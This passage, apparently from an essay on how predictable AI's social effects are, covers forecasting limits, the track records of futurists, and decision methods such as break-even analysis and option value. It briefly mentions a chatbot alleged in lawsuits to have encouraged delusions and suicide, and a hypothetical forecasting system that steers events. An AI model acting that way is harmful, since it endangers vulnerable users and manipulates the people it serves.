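Even if researchers understood each of the five areas, they would still need to know how the areas affect each other. Five areas can influence one another in 20 ways (5 × 4), and a list of 50 specific effects would have 2,450 possible influences between them. For example, AI might make hidden nuclear missiles easier to find. A country that feared losing its missiles might keep them ready to launch at short notice, which would make a false alarm from an automated warning system much more dangerous. Someone who studied only missile detection or only warning systems could miss this danger.

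Feedback can also make small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with a 1% error that doubles every year, the error reaches 64% after six years. Making the initial estimate ten times as accurate delays this by only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years. This is why better measurements extend weather forecasts by days rather than months. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) describes a similar problem for AI, since the world of 2035 will depend a lot on what happens in 2030, and the world of 2040 on what happens in 2035.

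But many social processes reduce differences instead of amplifying them. When a shortage of electricians raises their wages, more people train as electricians. Voters can remove a government whose policy fails. The feedback argument is therefore strongest where there are few such corrections, as in an arms race. Small differences also affect details much more than averages, so meteorologists who can't forecast the weather for a day next July can still say that July will be warmer than January.

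### The reference-class problem

Forecasters often start from how frequently something has happened in similar cases, called the reference class. For transformative AI, the forecast depends largely on which class they choose. If AI resembles electricity or the computer, adoption would probably take decades and economic growth would rise slightly. If it resembles the agricultural and industrial revolutions, there are only two earlier cases. Growth became roughly ten times as fast after the industrial revolution, and a similar change now would mean growth of 20% or more a year. If AI resembles the arrival of a more intelligent species, the only earlier case is humans, and many other species fared badly after we arrived.

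No statistical method can determine which reference class is right, because AI has something in common with all of them. A forecaster can weight each class and average the results, but the weights are a matter of judgement. People who disagree about whether AI is a normal technology will choose different weights and still disagree about as much as before.

Narrower questions are easier to answer because they have closer precedents. Machines have taken over parts of many occupations, and criminals have often adopted new technologies. Every historical event is unique in some way, but insurers can still set sensible premiums because the differences between one house fire and another mostly don't matter for pricing. AGI's effects are harder to predict because the feature that most distinguishes it from earlier technologies, the ability to do most cognitive work, is also the reason to expect large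 effects.

### Vinge's limit and the chess master

Vinge claimed that people cannot foresee what smarter minds will do. One argument for this is that if you could predict every move a chess master would make, you could play those moves yourself and be as good as the master. So if the master is better than you, you can't predict all the master's moves.

The usual reply, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made, is that you can still predict who will win. The rating system used in chess shows how confident you can be. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score (counting a draw as half a win) of

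1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player's expected score is 50% against an equal opponent, 91% with a lead of 400 points and 99% with a lead of 800. As the gap in skill widens, the weaker player finds the stronger player's moves harder to predict, but the result becomes easier to predict.

The reply works in chess because everyone knows that the master wants to win and what counts as winning. It would also work for an AI with known goals, and the prediction would be alarming if those goals conflicted with ours. But developers cannot yet reliably tell what goals a model has or how it would behave in new situations. Even if the goals were known, the outcome would be hard to predict, as it is when two chess masters play each other, if several equally capable AI systems worked for rival countries.

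Vinge's limit also matters less while people decide what AI is used for. A company that asks an AI to reduce its costs may not foresee how the AI will do it, but others can foresee that costs will probably fall. Fisher and Severini note that in 1983, Vinge himself was more confident that a singularity would come than he was about the technical process that would produce it. As in the chess reply, he was claiming to know the outcome without knowing the steps that would lead to it.

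### Tests of social prediction

One of the best tests of how unpredictable society is in practice is the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition based on a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the results. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

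The organisers scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the families used to train the models. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one about the child or family at age nine, did almost as well.

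Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between people who look identical in the data, and no algorithm can remove it without new information. Learning error comes from the model's mistakes about the average outcome for such people. One girl's grades fell after her father died, but his death came too late to be in the data the teams could use. A boy at an online school had a predicted grade average of 3.15. His actual average was 1.75 because he was working in the basement that term and often played video games there. No short list of missing variables that would have made the predictions much better emerged from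 the interviews, but 40 families were too few to establish how much of the error was irreducible.

Others have proposed different explanations. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) says the sample may have been too small for machine learning. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) points out that the teams made similar errors about the same people, and concludes that some individuals are hard to predict whatever the algorithm. The shared errors don't establish this, because any model with little useful information will predict values near the average and miss people far from it, and Salganik and colleagues found that most of the hardest cases were such people.

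A larger study suggests that the six outcomes were not unusually difficult to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes that tend to change slowly were much easier to predict, including height (0.62), household income (0.53) and whether the child's biological parents were married (0.63). The study did not test the newest AI methods, and its results so far come from half of the sample.

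From the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, asking for example whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did little better than chance on average and worse than simple statistical rules. Their accuracy declined as they looked further ahead, and was close to chance at about five years. Experts who drew on many different ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. More recently, *The Economist*'s forecasts for 2011 missed all three of the biggest world events of the first half of that year, according to an essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound.

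Tetlock later found that superforecasters could do much better, but mostly on precise questions with answers due within about a year. Forecasting AI's effects by 2036 is harder because the period is longer and nobody has examples of the outcome to learn from, whereas the Challenge teams had the age-fifteen results for half of the families.

### What forecasters can still predict

Society can be easier to predict than its members because individual surprises partly cancel out. Cantrell and colleagues found some sign of this even within families. Scales that combine several survey answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. If the errors for any two people have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average for n people, relative to the typical error for one person, is

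√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If people's outcomes are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the error in predicting the average for 10,000 people is 1% of the error for one person. But with a correlation of ρ = 0.1, it never falls below about 32%, however many people the average includes. In a normal year, deaths from heart disease are close to the first case. The effects of AI would be closer to the second, because a new model can change millions of people's work at the same time.

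Physical limits rule out some outcomes, such as another ten years of growth in training runs at today's rate. Incentives often show the direction of change. Companies will use AI where it clearly saves them money, and criminals will use it where it helps them steal. Neither prediction requires knowing which model they will use or how it will work.

AI's possible effects can therefore be sorted by how much anyone can foresee:

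| What people can foresee | Examples |
|---|---|
| The direction | Cheaper office work, faster research, more attempted cyberattacks |
| A wide range | GDP, the number of digital minds |
| A range that includes both improvement and harm | Inequality, the risk of war, how well people can tell what is true |
| Nothing specific | Effects that nobody has listed |

Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, based on the demand for them and the supply of chips. He uses the term for AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. His 95% confidence interval covers several orders of magnitude, partly because nobody knows how comfortable people will be with humanlike AI. This makes it hard for governments to plan, since they would need to prepare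 differently for a million artificial companions than for ten billion.

Effects in the third row are harder to plan for, because people don't know whether to encourage or resist them. Most of Clarke and Whittlestone's five areas belong there. Premise 4 is therefore well supported for war, power and public knowledge, but much less so for the cost of office work.

Comparing independent lists of effects gives a rough estimate of how many effects nobody has listed. Suppose two groups independently list 50 effects each, and 25 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's effects, so it probably found about half of all effects, which suggests a total of about 100. The two lists contain 75 between them, so about 25 would be missing. The true number would probably be higher, since people who read the same books tend to overlook the same things. Past technologies also had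 important effects that few people had listed in advance. Some of the missing effects would be good and others bad, and this estimate doesn't show whether they would cancel out when people make decisions.

### Whether AI could make society easier to forecast

AI might improve forecasts by finding patterns that people miss. In the Fragile Families case, this would reduce learning error. New models trained on many kinds of tables might do this, though Cantrell and colleagues say it is an open question how well they would perform on these data. Irreducible error can't be reduced without new information. AI assistants could supply some of it, since they may learn about people's plans and worries in far more detail than a survey can. Cantrell and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which a small survey predicted births better than a huge government register, largely because it recorded whether people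 intended to have children. But assistants could not have supplied information about events that had not yet happened, such as the death of the girl's father.

Popper's argument would still apply, so a society whose science depended on AI could not use that AI to predict what the society would know in ten years.

A trusted AI forecaster would also have more influence on events than any human forecaster. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* discusses a fictional system whose forecasts move share prices and votes, and which might nudge the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. Society could also become more predictable in worse ways. Clarke and Whittlestone consider the possibility of AI helping a totalitarian government stay in power for an extremely long time. Such a government's future would be fairly easy to forecast.

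AI would also have to improve forecasts faster than it speeds up change. In the earlier example, an initial error of 1% that doubled every year reached 64% after six years. If AI made the initial estimate ten times as accurate but also made events move twice as fast, the error would start at 0.1% and double every six months. It would reach 64% after about 4.7 years, so forecasters would see less far ahead than before.

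## Past predictions of what technology would do to society

Predicting that most families will own a car is different from predicting that cars will move homes and shops to the edge of town. Premise 4 is about how society changes, but most studies of old technology forecasts have scored predictions about the technology itself.

### Scored forecasts

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous works of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate the accuracy of each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating good enough to count as accurate.

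About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with at most 50% in each of the other eight fields. The experts rated forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers highest, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives lowest. Albright asked whether steady trends such as Moore's law had made computing more predictable than other fields. If so, AI might be more predictable too. But a forecast that businesses will use computers everywhere does not cover the effects on jobs or politics.

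Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations would arrive by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considered whether they meant something weaker, but found that they had given odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 (17% to 83%) for a separate list of "less likely" innovations. They must therefore have thought each item on the main list more than 83% likely.

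Later evaluations of other futurists reached very different conclusions. For Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), the consultancy Arb Research searched the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions, most of them for at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky chose these writers because they were famous for their stories, not for being right. Luu's *Futurist predictions* started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a third set of results, from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues.

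| Forecasts | Scored by | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Albright's panel | about 45% |
| Asimov | Arb Research | about 50% |
| Clarke | Arb Research | about 50% |
| Heinlein | Arb Research | about 35% |
| Patrick Dixon | Luu | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Luu | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Luu | 3% |
| Technology forecasts for up to 10 years ahead | Fye and colleagues | 38–39% |
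| Technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead | Fye and colleagues | 14% |

These percentages depend heavily on the scorer. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% on a list of 147 predictions, while Luu gave him 7% on the same list. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers scored another set of his predictions and could not decide about slightly more than a tenth of them. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model rescore some of Asimov's predictions, and its scores matched Arb's on seven out of ten.

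The percentages also depend on how hard the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, because Caplan mostly makes cautious predictions and bets against people who make rash ones. Karnofsky was more impressed by Asimov's 50% than by Clarke's similar score, because Asimov's correct predictions seemed less obvious. He concluded that long-range forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, but he had a reason to favor that conclusion, since he was already arguing that AI could make this the most important century.

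### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) reports that Open Philanthropy could not find a large, varied set of forecasts that were made at least ten years ahead and properly scored for accuracy, even after commissioning a new study.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable". Others can be checked. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the actual level was about 370. Both forecasts were close, but they concerned quantities with long, steady trends.

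Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes it hard to tell whether someone who got half of their predictions right was well calibrated, having been 50% confident, or badly overconfident, having been 90% confident. There is also usually nothing to compare the results with, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the trend, so Albright's 45% could reflect great foresight or very little.

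Muehlhauser also thinks people have overstated the best-known evidence against long-range forecasting. Tetlock's experts became less accurate when they looked three to five years ahead, but the decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had expected from others' descriptions. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Some slow political changes may therefore be predictable much more than five years ahead.

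### Technologies and their effects

The most relevant study for premise 4 is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true, and predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Experts were no more accurate about their own field than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change, so distrusting bold forecasts doesn't justify assuming that little will happen.

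Part of the gap may arise because predictions about society are often vaguer and so harder to count as fulfilled. But a gap is also to be expected because a predicted effect depends on more than the technology working. People also have to want the technology and use it in the expected way, and others must not react in a way that cancels the effect. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the effect is 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%, about half the chance that the technology works. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, gives the example of automated grocery stores, a forecast that failed because people did not want them, although they were technically feasible.

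Old magazines contain many good predictions of devices. The blogger Wang (2015) lists newspapers delivered electronically to the home (1938), video calls (1940) and driving without a map (1967). He also mentions a 1950 prediction that people in 2000 would have much less freedom to differ from their neighbours. In an earlier post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser also had the impression that futurists had been fairly good at judging what would become feasible, too optimistic about dates, and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences.

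Some predictions have been accurate. In June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, a committee of scientists in Chicago under James Franck warned the American government that using the bomb would start an arms race. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its first bomb about four years later, in August 1949.

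Telephone companies took decades to understand how people would use their product. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and the sociologist Claude Fischer found that American companies promoted it for business and household errands until the 1920s. Some discouraged customers from using it to chat. Odlyzko notes in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that the success of mobile phones later surprised some of their inventors and promoters.

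Sometimes the knowledge needed to foresee an effect does not exist yet. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928, and manufacturers valued them because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1973, the chemist James Lovelock and his colleagues found them in the air over the Atlantic and wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Popper's argument about future knowledge fits this case much better than it fits the arms race, which the physicists already knew enough to foresee.

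### Radiologists and translators

In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists and that AI would be better at the work within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016, according to an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average salary rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000, and in May 2026 about a fifth of the advertised jobs had been open for more than 60 days.

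Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis. He had forecast a capability, and AI has improved diagnostic accuracy. The mistake was to infer that hospitals would need fewer radiologists, who also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be liable if an AI missed a tumour. Demand for healthcare also grew, because the American population aged and more people had insurance.

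In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check which of its findings are false.

It is also easy to overstate how wrong Hinton's prediction was. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of about 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area alongside the prediction, but these staff are technologists, who operate the scanners, and Hinton's prediction was not about them. If payment rules change, his prediction might also turn out to have been early instead of wrong.

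People who agree about what a technology will be able to do can still disagree about whether it will create or destroy jobs. *Our AI Near-Future* (Ferguson, 2025) describes conversations with two eminent AI experts about translation. One thought AI would translate almost perfectly within five years and replace human translators. The other expected cheap translation to increase the amount of translated text so much that the world would need more human translators to check and correct the important parts.

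A short calculation shows what they disagree about. Let h be the human time needed per page, relative to today, and suppose the price falls in proportion. If demand has a constant price elasticity ε, the number of pages grows by a factor of h^(−ε), and employment changes by a factor of

h × h^(−ε) = h^(1−ε).

If AI cuts the human time by 90%, h is 0.1. Employment then falls by 68% if ε is 0.5, but rises by 58% if ε is 1.2. A forecaster who predicted the capability exactly could still get the direction wrong by misjudging ε, and nobody can measure ε at prices that have never been charged. If AI needed no human help at all, the formula would no longer apply and the jobs would disappear regardless of demand. Ferguson agreed with the second expert on translation but expected lawyers to do worse, because he doubted that cheaper legal work would create enough extra demand.

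### Election deepfakes

Many people expected 2024 to be the first AI election. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) reports that experts had warned AI would flood American voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. By January 2025, AI fakes appeared to have played only a minor role, though Ferguson thought it much too early to declare victory. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive.

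Two years later, AI-made political advertising arrived on a large scale. The figures come mainly from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements:

| Date | Spending on AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads |
|---|---|
| 2024 election cycle | $50,000 |
| Early September 2026 | at least $80 million |
| October 2026 | $137 million |
| After the November 2026 midterms | $187 million |

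Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) gives the September figure as a minimum. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports the figures for 2024 and October, and the last figure comes from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. More than 70% of the AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Ridout and Franz attribute the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws.

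The 2024 warnings would have seemed wrong in 2025, but by the end of 2026 they seemed more like warnings made one election too early. They were still only partly right, because much of the material came openly from campaigns and allied groups that paid to show it, and not every AI-generated ad is a deepfake. The spending also measures how much campaigns used AI, not how many votes it changed.

In 2018, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described the danger that voters would stop believing real recordings. They called it the "liar's dividend", because a politician caught on tape could claim that the tape was fake. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts now have this worry.

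### Companions, delusions and scientific papers

Some of AI's largest effects so far received less attention in advance than lost jobs and fake videos did. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, 404 Media reported in November 2026. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to turn to AI. About 93% of participants had at least one strong in-person friendship.

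Some researchers foresaw that people would treat machines as companions. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. Sherry Turkle argued in *Alone Together* (2011) that people were becoming ready to accept machines as companions. However, even Clarke and Whittlestone's careful 2022 survey of AI's lasting effects gave friendship little prominence, as none of its five areas is about it.

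Researchers also raised the possibility of psychiatric harm from chatbots before states sued over it. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that even brief contact with a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people. In 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial that asked whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, and he proposed a specific mechanism. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press, the complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI defends its safeguards, and the courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

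AI has increased scientific output faster than institutions can check it. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, explaining in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that its moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October.

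AI may be helping scientists come up with hypotheses faster than they can test them. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% reported a smaller one. These are scientists' own impressions, but they are what one would expect if AI sped up thinking more than laboratory work. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) had argued that AI could multiply papers without speeding up progress, because producing papers was not the bottleneck.

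### Hindsight and the choice of cases

In each of these cases, somebody described the effect before it became large. This is to be expected when many people make predictions. If 500 people write about the future of a technology, and each independently has a 1% chance of mentioning a particular effect, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%. A historian will therefore nearly always find someone who was right, but people at the time could not tell which of the 500 to believe.

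In 1945, the American government had conflicting expert forecasts of how soon other countries could build an atomic bomb. The Franck committee expected them to need three or four years, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was, which may partly explain why the committee's forecast now seems obviously better.

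The choice of cases also distorts the record. Writers repeat Hinton's prediction because it failed so clearly, whereas few people remember a correct prediction that hospitals would buy more software. Muehlhauser found that in most arguments about long-range forecasting, optimists list forecasts that came true and pessimists list failures. The cases of radiologists, deepfakes and companions are striking, and a random sample of predictions about AI might give a different picture. Wise's comparison deserves more weight than any of them because it covered many predictions, although it was limited to one country and ended in 1940.

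The evidence supports a narrower version of premise 4. Everyone can miss an effect, as happened with CFCs, but more often people have thought of the effect and don't know whether it will be large, when it will come, or which of many warnings to take seriously. Longer lists of possible effects would help little with this, but forecasts with probabilities and deadlines would help more because people could learn whose warnings to trust. LEAP has begun to collect such forecasts, but its questions about 2040 will be answered too late to guide decisions before 2036.

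## Whether unpredictability is a reason for concern now

If nobody can tell whether AI will make war more or less likely, there seems to be as much reason to hope as to worry. This is an objection to Premise 5, in which ignorance is a reason for concern. Philosophers discuss a more general version of the objection under the name "cluelessness".

### Cluelessness

James Lenman published the best-known version of this argument in 2000, as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out the steps. Many acts affect which people will exist, and those people will affect others for as long as there are people. Nobody can trace these effects, and the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady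 across the road. Helping her delays a few strangers by some seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that day, and therefore everything that child and its descendants do.

Greaves shows that these effects probably don't cancel out. Suppose an act has n further effects, and each adds or subtracts 1 unit of value with equal probability. The average size of the total, ignoring its sign, is about √(2n/π), which is 80 for 10,000 effects. A foreseen benefit of 1 is tiny by comparison, so nobody can be much more than 50% confident that an act will turn out for the best. The same holds for AI policy, since a rule that prevents an accident might also change which company leads the field, who grows rich and who wins an election. The strongest form of the objection is that people are clueless about both AI's effects and the effects of anything they might do in response.

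Greaves replies that people can still choose by expected value. For every strange chain of events in which a safety rule leads to a war, there is an equally plausible one in which the absence of the rule does. If people give both the same probability, the two cancel out in the expected value, and the choice depends on the foreseeable effects. It is like choosing between a gift of $1 and no gift when either choice comes with a coin toss for $80. Taking the dollar is still better, even though the toss will probably have a larger effect on how much money you end up with.

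Lenman rejects this reply because it relies on a principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities they have no evidence to choose between. The principle can lead to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover has a single colour, the probability that the cover is red could be 1/2 if the possibilities are red and not red, or 1/10 if they are ten different colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks a restricted version must be true, because without one people could not learn anything from medical trials.

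She considers complex cluelessness more serious. In these cases, people have specific reasons to expect good long-term effects from an act and different specific reasons to expect bad ones, and they do not know how to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both for and against a larger population. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply.

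Slowing down AI is a similar case. It would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but it would also delay new medicines and might let a less careful developer take the lead. The objection is therefore strong against confident claims that the world should speed up or slow down AI, but much weaker against measures whose known effects are mostly good, such as keeping paper records in hospitals in case of a cyberattack.

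Cluelessness does not support complacency either, because leaving AI alone is also a choice with unforeseeable effects. Greaves points out that decisions about going to war, raising taxes or having children raise the same problem, and people make them anyway. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, it affects every decision and gives no special reason to ignore AI.

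### Convex harms and convex gains

Even if AI's effects are as likely to be better than expected as worse, the good and bad possibilities may not balance. Suppose the damage from a shock grows with the square of its size. A certain shock of 4 then costs 4² = 16. An even chance of 0 or 8 has the same average size, but its expected cost is (0² + 8²)/2 = 32. In general,

expected damage = (average shock)² + variance,

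so greater uncertainty raises the expected damage even when the average shock stays the same. Mathematicians call a function that curves upwards in this way convex.

Harm often grows faster than the size of the shock when society can absorb small shocks but not large ones. A hospital with 20 free beds can take in 20 extra patients, but many people may die if 200 arrive. Speed matters for the same reason. If harm equals the square of the shock, a shock of 8 in one year would do 64 units of harm, while eight yearly shocks of 1 would do 8 in total, provided society recovered from each before the next. Losing the same number of jobs could therefore do much less harm over thirty years than over three.

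Gains can be convex too. If the gain from a discovery grew with the square of its size, an even chance of 0 or 8 would be worth twice as much as a certain 4. Gains are also convex when people can discard failures. A research project that is equally likely to be worth +8 or −8 has an average value of zero, but if the researchers can drop it without loss when it goes badly, its average value is 4. If the possible values were +16 and −16, it would be 8.

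Whether unpredictability is bad depends partly on whether people can undo the bad outcomes. Nobody can recall a pathogen after it has spread. But a company can withdraw a chatbot that nobody likes, so for ordinary products unpredictability may even be a reason for optimism.

An extra dollar matters more to people who have less money. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. An even chance of gaining or losing half your income is then as bad as a guaranteed loss of about 13%, because √(1.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.87. But a large enough potential gain would make up for the risk. An even chance of tripling or halving your income is as good as a guaranteed gain of about 22%. Since AI might raise incomes enormously, the fact that harm grows faster than the size of a loss does not by itself show that AI's effects will be bad on balance.

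### Break-even probabilities

Concern can be justified even if AI's effects will probably be good. Suppose preparing for a disaster costs 1 and reduces the loss from 100 to 40. If p is the probability of the disaster, preparing is worth the cost when

p × (100 − 40) > 1,

which means when p is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. People don't have to know p exactly, as long as they agree that it is higher than this.

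Here p is the probability of the disaster, which is lower than the probability of AGI if AGI would probably not cause it. If, for illustration, AGI had a one-in-ten chance of causing the disaster, a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would make p 4%, and each unit spent on preparation would save 2.4 on average. With the 15% chance of AGI that LEAP's forecasts imply, p would be 1.5%, and preparation would save slightly less than was spent on it. Disagreements about when AGI will arrive can therefore change the decision, though AI that falls short of AGI could also cause a disaster, which would make p higher.

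The threshold also depends on how likely the preparation is to work and on its side effects. If it has only a one-in-four chance of working, p has to be above 6.7%. If it works but has side effects that add an average loss of 2, p has to be above 5%.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the law professor Cass Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for regulators who know only a range of outcomes. He imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth having even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits will fall. By the same reasoning, regulators should not ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of at least $600 million. The method fails if both the costs and the benefits could be anywhere from zero to $900 billion.

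It can also fail when the range of probabilities is too wide. If experts put p between 2% and 30%, all of them should favour preparing in the example above. If they put it between 0.5% and 30%, preparing is justified at some values but not at others. Greaves suggests that being clueless may mean that the evidence allows a range of probabilities that support different choices.

### Option value

Break-even analysis compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait and learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied how this affects decisions that nobody can reverse, such as building on wild land. A later paper by one of them, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple model with two periods. If B is the later benefit of building and W is the later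 benefit of leaving the land wild, then

option value = E[max(B, W)] − max(E[B], E[W]),

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what people can expect if they choose after learning B and W, and the second is what they can expect if they have to choose before.

The same model applies to a company deciding whether to publish the weights of an AI system, the numbers needed to run it. Once other people have copied the weights, the company cannot take them back. Suppose publishing brings a benefit of 5 this year. Next year, everyone will find out whether the lasting effects are worth +40 or −30, which are equally likely.

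| Choice | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 5 | (40 − 30)/2 = 5 | 10 |
| Publish next year without learning anything | 0 | (40 − 30)/2 = 5 | 5 |
| Wait, learn, and publish only if the effects are good | 0 | (40 + 0)/2 = 20 | 20 |

A company that ignored the chance to learn would compare 10 with 5 and publish now. The option value is 20 − 5 = 15, which makes waiting the better choice. This holds even if the company is not risk-averse. Fisher shows that option value is never negative.

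Option value also grows with uncertainty. If the lasting effects were worth +80 or −70, their average would still be 5, but waiting would be worth 40. This is the most direct link between premises 4 and 5, because the less predictable AI's effects are, the more valuable it is to be able to change course.

But waiting is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone built on the land. With AI, though, people learn a lot by using it. If the company could learn about the effects only by publishing the weights, waiting would be worth just 5. A limited release may then be best, because it provides information and the company can still stop.

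Delay can also have irreversible effects. If the model would help doctors save lives this year, the first-year benefit might be 20 instead of 5. Publishing now would then be worth 25, compared with 20 for waiting, and the deaths during the delay would be permanent. The OECD notes that both the costs of a policy and the benefits people give up can be irreversible.

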